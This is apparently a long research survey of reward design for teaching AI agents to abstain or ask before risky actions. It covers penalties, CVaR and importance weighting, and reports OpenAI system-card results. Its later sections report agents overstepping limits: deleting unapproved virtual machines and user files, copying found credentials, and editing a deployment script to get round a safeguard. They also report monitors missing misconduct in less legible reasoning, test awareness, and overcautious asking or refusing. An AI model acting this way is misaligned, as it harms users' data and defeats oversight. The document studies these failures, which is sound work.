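*TIAR* builds on TruthRL by using the other responses in the group to measure difficulty. If a share *p̂* of the attempted answers is correct, it adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. This adds 0.5 when one attempt is correct and three are wrong, and subtracts 0.5 when three are correct and one is wrong. The adjustment is zero at 50%, so it strengthens the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it, without moving the threshold. It does not depend on the stakes.

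*TIAR* was better than TruthRL at abstaining when appropriate on 17 of 31 sets of questions, with almost the same accuracy. Each method had one training run of only 20 updates, and 17 out of 31 could easily be chance. When the adjustment was 0.3 times as strong, both abstention and accuracy were much worse, which suggests that the results are sensitive to small changes in training.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results. Setting every penalty to one makes no difference if the penalty is already one. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points.

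### How large the penalty is when training starts

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested how large a penalty can get before a model stops trying. In its setup, the model chooses between a safe response, which always earns *b*, and an attempt, which earns *r* if it succeeds. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the simplest prediction is that the model keeps trying when *pr* > *b*.

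Abstention fits this pattern. Adding λ to each reward in the usual rule gives 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model should then keep answering if λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). Qwen2.5-1.5B got 70.1% of its answers right on grade-school mathematics problems, so its limit was about 2.3. Two runs with a penalty λ of about 9 collapsed into abstention. One run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering, although that penalty was also above the limit.

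A model can avoid collapse slightly above the limit if it improves quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this on a logic task where the model could either claim without proof that a conclusion followed, or try to demonstrate that it did not. Some runs rewarded valid demonstrations. Others gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start but no increase as the model improved. In nine matched pairs where attempting a demonstration was not worthwhile at first, five of the runs that rewarded valid demonstrations recovered or stayed honest, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

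They also found direct evidence that training on one kind of case affects the others. In a bug-finding task, the model could either report a bug with an example of the failure or declare the program correct. When one model trained only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it recognised as correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. By analogy, an agent trained only on dangerous deletions might learn to ask before renaming a scratch file.

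A developer can try to prevent early collapse by making attempts worthwhile first and reducing their relative reward later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the harder version of the logic task. They first trained the model for 200 steps with a reward for valid work only, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the less generous reward, and the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Models that received the less generous reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. However, the first group had trained for longer in total, and the schedule has been tried only on this logic task.

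Evidence on early penalties from agents with tools is less direct. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls discourages useful exploration of hard problems. Their agents use search and a Python interpreter to answer mathematical and factual questions. The method multiplies the reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-kn},$$

where *d* is the share of rollouts that failed, *n* is the number of tool calls beyond the fewest in any correct rollout, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. If nearly every rollout fails, extra calls cost almost nothing. The penalty grows by itself as the agent improves.

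With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was about 7% higher than with GRPO, and the agent made 18% fewer tool calls. The method also changes other parts of training, so the penalty may not account for all of this improvement. The method would also need adapting for risky actions. If one rollout deletes a volume without checking and happens to be right, its call count becomes the minimum that other rollouts are compared against, and the careful rollouts lose reward for their checks.

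Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a very small model that wrote social media posts. Several penalties for poor style added up to more than the usual reward, and the model fell back on copying familiar text. Krishnan and Evans then cut the penalties by 60 to 75%. Their account is an informal observation without a controlled comparison.

### How much answering everything loses

The results on question answering fit together better when one compares how many points a model would lose by answering every question.

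| Task | Penalty | Average score if answering everything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, 1.5B model | 4.5 | about −2.0 | Collapse |
| Grade-school mathematics, 1.5B model | about 9 | about −2.0 | Collapse |
| Grade-school mathematics, 1.5B model | about 3 | about −0.2 | Kept answering |
| Difficult mathematics, 4B model | 10 | about −0.3 | Abstained on 34% |
| Mathematics and factual questions, 4B model | 0 to 9, stated | about 0 | Followed the stated targets |

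The fourth row comes from the separate models in *Honesty over Accuracy*, and the last from He and colleagues' RLEC method. The scores in these two rows are rough because they use accuracy measured after training. Five results from different set-ups can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an agent can keep acting despite a small average loss but not a large one.

An agent with realistic damage penalties would start with a very large loss. In the earlier example with log-uniform stakes up to $1 million, never asking loses an average of $1,448 per task, compared with $2 for always asking. If one gate controls all the agent's decisions, losses on high-stakes tasks could close it for trivial tasks too. Unlike a model that abstains, the agent would still get work done, but only by asking about everything, much like Composer when it fell back on asking questions.

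Dividing every reward in an episode by *M*<sup>*b*</sup>, as the adaptation of RLEC to agents does, also changes this starting point. The average losses below are for the same hypothetical agent.

| Exponent *b* | Always acting | Always asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,448 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

At *b* = 0.75, always acting and always asking lead to almost equal losses, so an agent that has not yet learned to read the amount has little reason to drift towards either. The best exponent depends on the error probability and the range of stakes. It would also have to change as the agent improves, since a lower error probability reduces the loss from always acting and leaves the loss from always asking unchanged.

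## Rare actions with very large losses

A reward can balance asking and acting on average, but the agent will learn that balance only if training includes enough large losses. Suppose that one task in 2,000 puts more than $100,000 at stake and that 1% of unchecked actions are wrong. An agent that never checks then causes a large loss about once in 200,000 tasks. Acting unchecked on one of these high-stakes tasks loses at least $1,000 on average, while asking first costs $2. But 99 times out of 100 the unchecked action goes well and earns $2 more than asking, so nearly every update on these tasks reinforces acting without asking.

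Many training runs are far too short for this. In Dong and colleagues' SafeTask experiments, a run had 40 steps, with 16 requests per step and 32 rollouts per request, or 20,480 rollouts in total. At the hypothetical rates above, a run of that length has about an 8% chance of containing at least one large loss. The agent would need about 600,000 unchecked tasks to raise that chance to 95%.

The losses become even rarer as the agent improves. Once it asks before 99% of its large actions, a large loss occurs about once in 20 million tasks. Between losses, the few large actions it takes without asking usually earn more reward than asking would have, which pushes the agent back towards not asking.

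### Disasters that training forgets

This relapse is an old problem in reinforcement learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied it in deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action from a store of past experience. In one simple game, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it goes over the edge. The network quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it forgot this and moved uphill wherever it stood.

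Large penalties do not solve this, because they are deleted from the agent's stored experiences along with the deaths. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the deaths more often than other experiences, but that didn't help.

*Trial without Error* (2017) found that an agent penalised for catastrophes reduced them to a low rate but not to zero. In Pong, a related agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. It made fewer of these attempts only when its learning rate was set to zero, which suggests that continued training was making it forget.

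These were small networks playing games. But GRPO normally doesn't store old rollouts, so a language-model agent could plausibly forget in the same way. The risk seems greatest for an agent that keeps training on live use, as Composer does.

### Showing large stakes or errors more often

A developer can safely make tasks with large stakes more common in training, because the agent can see when the stakes are large. If half the tasks had large stakes, an agent that never checked would cause a large loss about once in 200 tasks.

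Making errors more common in training would teach the agent to ask too often, because it can't see in advance which actions will go wrong. If the error probability is 1% and a question costs $2, asking is worthwhile when an error would lose more than $200. If the developer plants hidden traps so that 20% of unchecked actions go wrong, that threshold falls to $10. The agent would then learn to ask about every action with a possible loss between $10 and $200, which is needless in real use.

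Importance weights correct this. The developer multiplies each case's contribution to the update by its true probability divided by its probability in training:

$$w_{\text{error}} = \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.05, \qquad w_{\text{clean}} = \frac{0.99}{0.80} \approx 1.24.$$

The average loss from acting is then 0.20 × 0.05 × *M*, or 0.01*M*, which is the correct value. The weights average 1, so a question still costs $2 and the threshold returns to $200. For a $100,000 action, the standard deviation of the weighted loss is about $2,000, compared with $9,950 without oversampling, so the same precision takes about one twenty-fifth as many attempts.

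The weight must depend on the case, not the outcome. A rollout with a planted trap must get a weight of 0.05 even if the agent asks about the trap and avoids it. Otherwise, training would compare asking on one mixture of cases with acting on another.

The formula for the weights comes from *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008). They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. Their program adjusted the simulated failure rate according to how much failures contributed to the value of the network, and settled on about one failure per link every 54 days. After weighting, its estimates of the network's value converged quickly, while the standard method's estimates were noisy and took much longer.

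Frank and colleagues estimated only how well a fixed strategy performs, and they assumed that the rare events did not depend on the agent's actions. Hidden hazards, such as a staging volume that also serves production, fit this assumption, but the agent's own mistakes don't. A developer can make a hazard more frequent by putting two customers with the same name in the database, but can't make the agent misread invoices more often without changing the agent.

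Very small weights can cause trouble too. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) restricts the weights to between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. In the example above, this would raise the error weight from 0.05 to 0.2, and the threshold above which the agent learns to ask would fall from $200 to about $52. A developer who uses these limits should not raise the error rate above 5%.

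Oversampling also can't fix a reward that favours the wrong action. In two of their benchmarks for tool-using agents, Dong and colleagues included hidden hazards in 40% of training rollouts, then weighted those rollouts by 0.25 and the rest by 1.5 to match a true hazard rate of 10%. On one of these benchmarks, CAPE-Bench, training with GRPO still raised Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking in hazardous cases from 31% to 86%.

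### Charging for the risk before anything goes wrong

A developer who knows the error probability *e* can subtract the expected loss, *eM*, from the reward every time the agent acts without checking, whether or not an error follows. An unchecked action with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 then always receives a $1,000 penalty. This leaves the average penalty unchanged but removes the noise caused by whether an error happens to occur.

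This charge also solves much of the problem with group normalisation. In the earlier group of eight, all four acting rollouts would lose $1,000 in every group, so asking would get an advantage of +1 and acting −1. The sign would be right at any stakes, although normalisation would still erase the size of the difference. Because the charge doesn't depend on a disaster happening, every unchecked large action gives the agent a training signal about the risk.

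The weakness is that someone has to estimate *e*, the probability of error. If the estimate is ten times too high, the agent will start asking at a tenth of the stakes at which it should. In a simulated environment, the developer knows how often each hazard occurs, which helps with the estimate. But the penalty also has to fall when the agent reduces the risk. If a clean check lowers the error probability from 2% to 0.5% and the program still applies the penalty for 2%, the agent loses reward for running the check and gains none for reducing the risk. Using the agent's own stated probability would be worse, unless the reward also scores its accuracy, because the agent could avoid the penalty by stating a lower number.

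Lipton and colleagues learned the estimate from data. Their method, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. It multiplies this probability by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the value the agent is learning. The second network has its own permanent store of dangerous situations, so it doesn't forget them. In the hill game, all agents trained this way stopped dying within 14 runs.

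In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, Lipton and colleagues first had the network predict danger only a short way ahead. In the failed runs, it gave a warning only in the last five steps, when the pole could no longer be saved, so they extended the window to 20 steps. For an agent with tools, the penalty similarly has to apply while a check can still change the outcome.

However, their method contains the oversampling trap, because half of the second network's training examples are dangerous and half are safe. If the network couldn't tell dangerous deletions from safe ones, it would put the risk of each deletion at 50%, even if only 1% of deletions go wrong. This overestimate does little harm in games where a good player rarely needs to enter a dangerous situation, which their proof also assumes. An agent whose job includes large deletions needs accurate probabilities, so with a 1% rate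 a developer would have to weight the dangerous examples by 0.02 and the safe ones by 1.98.

### Trying both options and searching for failures

A developer can also start from a saved state and run the same decision with and without a question, as Liu and colleagues did to train SURE-Act. This removes differences between tasks from the comparison. But a single run without the question usually misses a rare error. If the danger comes from a hidden fact that is true 1% of the time, the developer can instead run the action once with the fact true and once with it false, then weight the two losses by 0.01 and 0.99. These two runs give the average loss if nothing else in the outcome depends on chance.

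Stopping runs early can ruin the comparison. In a second environment, Liu and colleagues cut each run off after a fixed number of turns, and the scoring program gave zero to every run that had not ended by itself. Only handing the task to a person ended a run properly. The controller trained on these scores chose to hand over at all 6,771 decisions. They attribute this to the scoring and draw no conclusion about the method.

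Adversarial search looks for failures on purpose. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a sampler to find a language model's low-reward outputs, so that rare failures appear in more updates. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. Complete runs of a language-model workflow seldom reach the steps that produce the worst results, so the method samples selected steps.

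Search can uncover failures that nobody thought to plant, but it doesn't show how often an agent would fail in those ways. If red-teamers invent a scenario in which a harmless-looking folder holds the only copy of a contract, nobody can calculate the scenario's weight, because nobody knows how common such folders are. Training on many such scenarios without weights would teach the agent that trivial deletions are dangerous. A sampler that draws from known probabilities avoids this problem, because the program can use them to calculate the weights.

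### Conditional value at risk

All of these methods still aim for the best average. Another approach is to train on the bad outcomes alone. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha\,],$$

where *q*<sub>α</sub> is the reward that separates the worst share α from the rest.

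Suppose an agent takes an action 100 times, with a 1% chance each time of an error that loses $100, and one attempt goes wrong. The average loss is $1. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average loss over the worst five attempts, which is $20 because one lost $100 and the other four lost nothing. Asking first would cost $2 every time, so acting without asking has the lower average loss, but asking has the lower CVaR.

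As long as errors are rarer than α, the CVaR of acting is −*eM*/α. At α = 5%, using CVaR therefore has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the damage penalty by 20. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) derives the same factor for rare dangers in motion planning. The table shows the stakes above which asking is better than acting if a question costs $2.

| Error probability | Ordinary average | Damage penalty × 20 | CVaR at 5% |
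|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $200 | $10 | $10 |
| 10% | $20 | $1 | $2 |

The last row differs because more than 5% of attempts go wrong. The worst 5% are then all errors, so raising the error probability further makes no difference.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train on this measure with a policy gradient, the family of methods to which GRPO also belongs. For *N* rollouts, the update is

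$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i),$$

where *q̂* is the estimated cutoff and ∇ log π(τ<sub>i</sub>) is the change to the model that makes rollout *i* more likely. They tested the method on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. The resulting player had a lower average score than one trained normally, but a better average over its worst 5% of games. It avoided building deep gaps, which can earn a lot when a piece fills them but raise the risk of losing.

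In this update, *R*<sub>i</sub> − *q̂* is never positive, so training can make bad rollouts less likely but never directly reinforces a good one. The update also discards 95% of the rollouts when α is 5%. With α at 1%, Tamar and colleagues had only two useful games in each batch of 200, and importance sampling more than doubled the speed of learning. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes wasted samples as a major difficulty.

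Greenberg and colleagues show that ignoring good rollouts can stop learning. In their maze, the short path to the goal passes a place where a guard is present 20% of the time and demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short path has the best average score, but the long path has the best CVaR at 5%. An agent trained with the standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the method learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, and these never included the long path. In most steps, the agent wandered until time ran out in all of the worst episodes, scoring −32 in each, and because the scores were equal, the update was zero.

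The solution is to start training on all the episodes and gradually narrow to the worst 5%, while a sampler makes risky conditions, such as an expensive guard, more common. The agent learned the short path with only the gradual schedule, and with only the sampler it still didn't learn from the successful episodes. It learned the long path when training used both.

In another test, an agent had to run enough servers to handle rare peaks in demand. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers all the time. The improved agent ran five and added more during peaks, so its caution was much closer to proportional to the stakes.

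A language-model agent would be vulnerable to the same failures. The worst 5% of a group of eight rollouts is less than one rollout. If no rollout in the group makes an error, the ones that asked a question get the lowest rewards, so training on the worst rollout would discourage asking. If the program instead used the worst 5% of a large batch with mixed stakes, that 5% would consist of big losses and unfinished tasks, and the agent would learn little about when it can issue a $15 refund without asking.

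### Tail-weighted training for language models

Researchers have recently applied such objectives to language models, though mostly to text responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for several levels of α. A developer could adapt this to agents by choosing a smaller α when the stakes are higher. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of harm in a model's responses instead of the average harm. *RiskPO* (2025) and *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) use risk-based objectives to improve reasoning, not safety.

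There is less work on agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a budget shared across the steps of a workflow to limit the risk of rare, severe failures. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) adds CVaR to the training objective of web agents and notes that such methods are rarely applied to agents that use tools.

The most detailed results for tool-using agents come from Dong and colleagues, whose method, TAP, replaces the average reward with

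$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\,[e^{\beta R}], \qquad \beta = -2.$$

Because β is negative, low rewards count for much more than high ones. In the earlier example, acting directly has a 10% chance of a harm that subtracts 1.5 from the reward, while checking first subtracts 0.3. Acting directly scores −0.15 on average but −0.53 on this measure, so checking becomes the better choice.

TAP first applies group normalisation, which turns each reward into a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, and then gives each rollout in a group of *G* the advantage

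$$A_i = 1 - G\,\frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

In a group of eight with one large loss, the harmful rollout gets −6.87 instead of −2.65. The table shows the share of hazardous SafeTask runs in which the agents caused harm.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO with a limit on the harm rate | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
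| GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP without normalisation | 71.9% | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Of the training methods, only TAP made all three agents safer than before training. The agents trained with TAP still completed at least 94% of the tasks without a hazard, but they caused harm in more than half of the hazardous runs, and OLMo-3-7B improved by only three percentage points. Instructing the untrained models to check that an action is safe before changing or deleting data also reduced harm in all three. For OLMo-3-7B, this instruction worked slightly better than TAP, with harm in 80.0% of hazardous runs.

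TAP also depends on failures occurring fairly often in its rollouts. In a hypothetical group of 32 rollouts in which half ask first, it favours asking only if acting causes a large loss more than about 4% of the time, compared with just under 10% for ordinary GRPO. The hazards in SafeTask have a median probability of 8%. With a 1% hazard, most groups would contain no loss, and in those groups TAP would discourage asking about as strongly as GRPO does. A developer would need to oversample the hazard first.

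TAP also does not make caution grow with the damage. Because it normalises the rewards, a single loss in a group leads to the same update whether it is $1,000 or $1 million. Without normalisation, the objective makes the agent too cautious about large losses, even when an error is very unlikely. If a loss is 100 units, acting scores about −97.7 with a 1% error probability and −95.4 with a 0.01% error probability. The agent would ask in both cases, even if the penalty for asking were 90 units.

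On CAPE-Bench, TAP cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 31% to zero, because the model learned to ask for permission in almost every episode. The penalty for a violation there was either 1 or 1.5, so the result can't show whether the model would stop asking when little was at stake.

The experiments do not show that a proper damage penalty would have failed. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly had a higher average reward than the best safe approach. On the other two benchmarks, they set the penalty for checking so that acting directly was ahead by 0.10. GRPO therefore learned the behaviour its reward favoured. Group normalisation also weakened the effect of the eightfold penalty. The relevant comparison for TAP is mean-centred training with penalties that reflect the actual damage.

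For errors rarer than α, a larger penalty has the same effect as CVaR without discarding any rollouts. It also lets the developer weight some losses more heavily than others. CVaR at α = 5% multiplies a $10 loss and a $100,000 loss by the same factor of 20, so the agent asks more about small losses too. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt a company, the developer can set the damage penalty for that loss at $1 million and leave the penalty for the $10 loss at $10.

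## What developers have trained into deployed agents

The rewards described so far come mostly from research papers, which publish their formulas, but companies that sell agents usually keep theirs private. A partial exception is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report for a new version of its coding agent. It describes how OpenAI trained the agent not to destroy a user's work.

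OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the rollout. For example, if a user corrects a line in a file that the agent is editing, the agent may see code it didn't write and reset the file to the last committed version. This erases the user's correction, which often has no other copy. OpenAI warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" pose a similar risk, because the commands used to fulfill them can permanently delete files.

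Reinforcement learning recreated this situation with a second model that played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the agent would settle such conflicts with the user before continuing.

OpenAI says only that this reward depends on whether the user's edits survived, and does not mention scaling it by how much work was lost. A fixed reward would not make caution grow with the stakes. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 and leaving the user's edits alone earns 0.5. Overwriting the edits then increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 50 percentage points, whether the edits are a corrected typo or three days of work.

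### Scores for preserving a user's work

OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describe the same training without the added instructions. To measure the training's effect, OpenAI built a test in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting changes planted in its workspace. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long rollout and leave the user's work intact. The table, in which higher scores are better, also includes results from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

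| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, apparently the first model with this training, scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had an updated base model and new training for very long tasks, so the reward may not account for all of that small gain.

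The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's description of the reward had not changed, but the added instructions were new. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later disclosed that the company had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to keep these scores high, so some of the jump probably came from the prompt. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without the extra cautious prompting. The flagship, Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same set of results.

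The harder test suggests that training with the reward produced a fairly narrow habit. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at leaving edits alone, but worse at separating the user's work from its own when it had to clean up. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 directly on that problem, using simulated user work that the model had to protect, and the score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.08 to 0.53.

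An agent that never edits anything would get a perfect score for avoiding destructive actions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also reports a score for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything, which an agent can't raise by doing nothing. Sol and GPT-5.5 both score 0.44. If this score counts the runs that met both conditions, Sol failed the task in almost half of the runs in which it left the user's data intact. The tasks are difficult, so excessive caution may not be the reason.

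### Operator's confirmation policy

OpenAI has trained its agents to follow a written policy on when to check with the user. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early version for Operator, an agent that used a web browser through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenAI sorted Operator's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, such as trading stocks, and on some sensitive sites it paused when the user stopped watching.

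Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled expected use and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. If an agent is wrong 13% of the time and a question costs $2, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than about $15, so asking before most purchases made sense. For a much more reliable agent, the same policy would produce many needless questions.

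On 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of cases that required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught only 17%, the rate Hyrax reported for dangerous commands early in a session, confirmations would prevent about 16% of the mistakes.

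The 92% figure also doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI did test for another form of excessive caution, refusing harmless requests. Operator responded properly to 55% of the requests in that test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

When people write a policy, they weigh the stakes in advance, and training only has to teach the agent to follow it. The developer does not have to put a number on every possible loss. However, a category such as "purchases" covers both a $5 lunch and a $5,000 laptop, and the policy does not account for how likely the agent is to be wrong.

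Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has trained its models to follow fixed rules for high-risk actions together with a confirmation policy that developers supply in the prompt. Before that, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. A developer could now require confirmation only for purchases above $100, for example. In OpenAI's tests of confirmations during computer use, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 on financial transactions and on high-stakes messages, and 0.94 on other actions.

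### Actions that GPT-5.6 took without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in a simulation based on the company's internal coding work. Researchers took records of real agent sessions, removed the last turn, and had each model produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses so that the agents couldn't damage real systems.

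A monitoring model rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the conduct is part of a broader harmful plan. The levels measure intent and the user's likely reaction as well as harm, so they can't be used as a scale of damage.

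Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. The company saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. In one case from that monitoring, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. Checking with the user first would probably have prevented the loss, as in the PocketOS incident.

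In another case, Sol found that a job could not read its files. It searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not permitted it to search for credentials or copy them. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the prompt urges the model to keep going. A reward for finishing tasks could also encourage such persistence, but the card does not trace the problem to a particular reward.

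The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model deleted users' files in a handful of cases after its release. It was running with full access and no protective sandbox, mishandled the $HOME setting, and wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. Asking before risky deletions may not help in such a case, because the agent does not realise what it is about to delete. Displaying the path first would take almost no effort. A damage penalty could encourage that check in training, since the penalty applies whether or not the agent expected the harm.

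### GPT-6 Astra with and without a policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much less harm in a new test of computer and browser use. The agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The test is adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task can be done safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. The table gives the share of harmful outcomes for Sol and Astra.

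| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so this is clearer evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between models. However, it shows the effect of instructions rather than rewards. Astra made slightly fewer unauthorised transactions without the policy than Sol did with it, so Astra depends much less on being told when to ask.

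The test also shows a weakness in the older confirmation scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, but in this test it made unauthorised ones in 7.4% of cases even with the policy. An agent that usually asks before a purchase can still misjudge what the user has already approved.

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement in alignment over Sol to changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to any one reward. OpenAI discloses that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but not how large the penalties are or whether they grow with the harm. The test doesn't vary the stakes, so an unauthorised $10 order and an unauthorised $10,000 order would each count as one transaction.

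Astra was more cautious in the higher-stakes of two other OpenAI tests, but the tests differ in much more than their stakes. When Astra met a warning or an access restriction in mostly low-stakes office work, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. When it could cheat on a very hard hacking exercise by attacking the surrounding infrastructure, it never did, while Sol made a substantial attempt in 55.4% of runs. Showing whether the stakes made the difference would require a matched pair of tests in which only the possible loss changed.

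### Fewer flags in simulated coding work

OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal coding work, this time with 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra still overreached at times. For example, when a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy.

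*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives some reason to trust such comparisons. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in GPT-5.4's behaviour, while tests on deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted seven.

However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misconduct than Sol's. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misconduct. This matters less for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise from the actions alone. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was still about 57%.

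*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from flags on everyday tasks. The objection is weaker for estimates of how often an agent oversteps in ordinary work, but it does apply to rare disasters. A loss that occurs once in 200,000 tasks, the hypothetical rate used earlier, has only about a 24% chance of appearing at least once in 54,218 tasks.

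### Asking without waiting, and longer work

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some cases it identified them as automated in its reasoning. A reward for asking therefore has to depend on what the agent does after it asks, as in the training Sha and colleagues designed.

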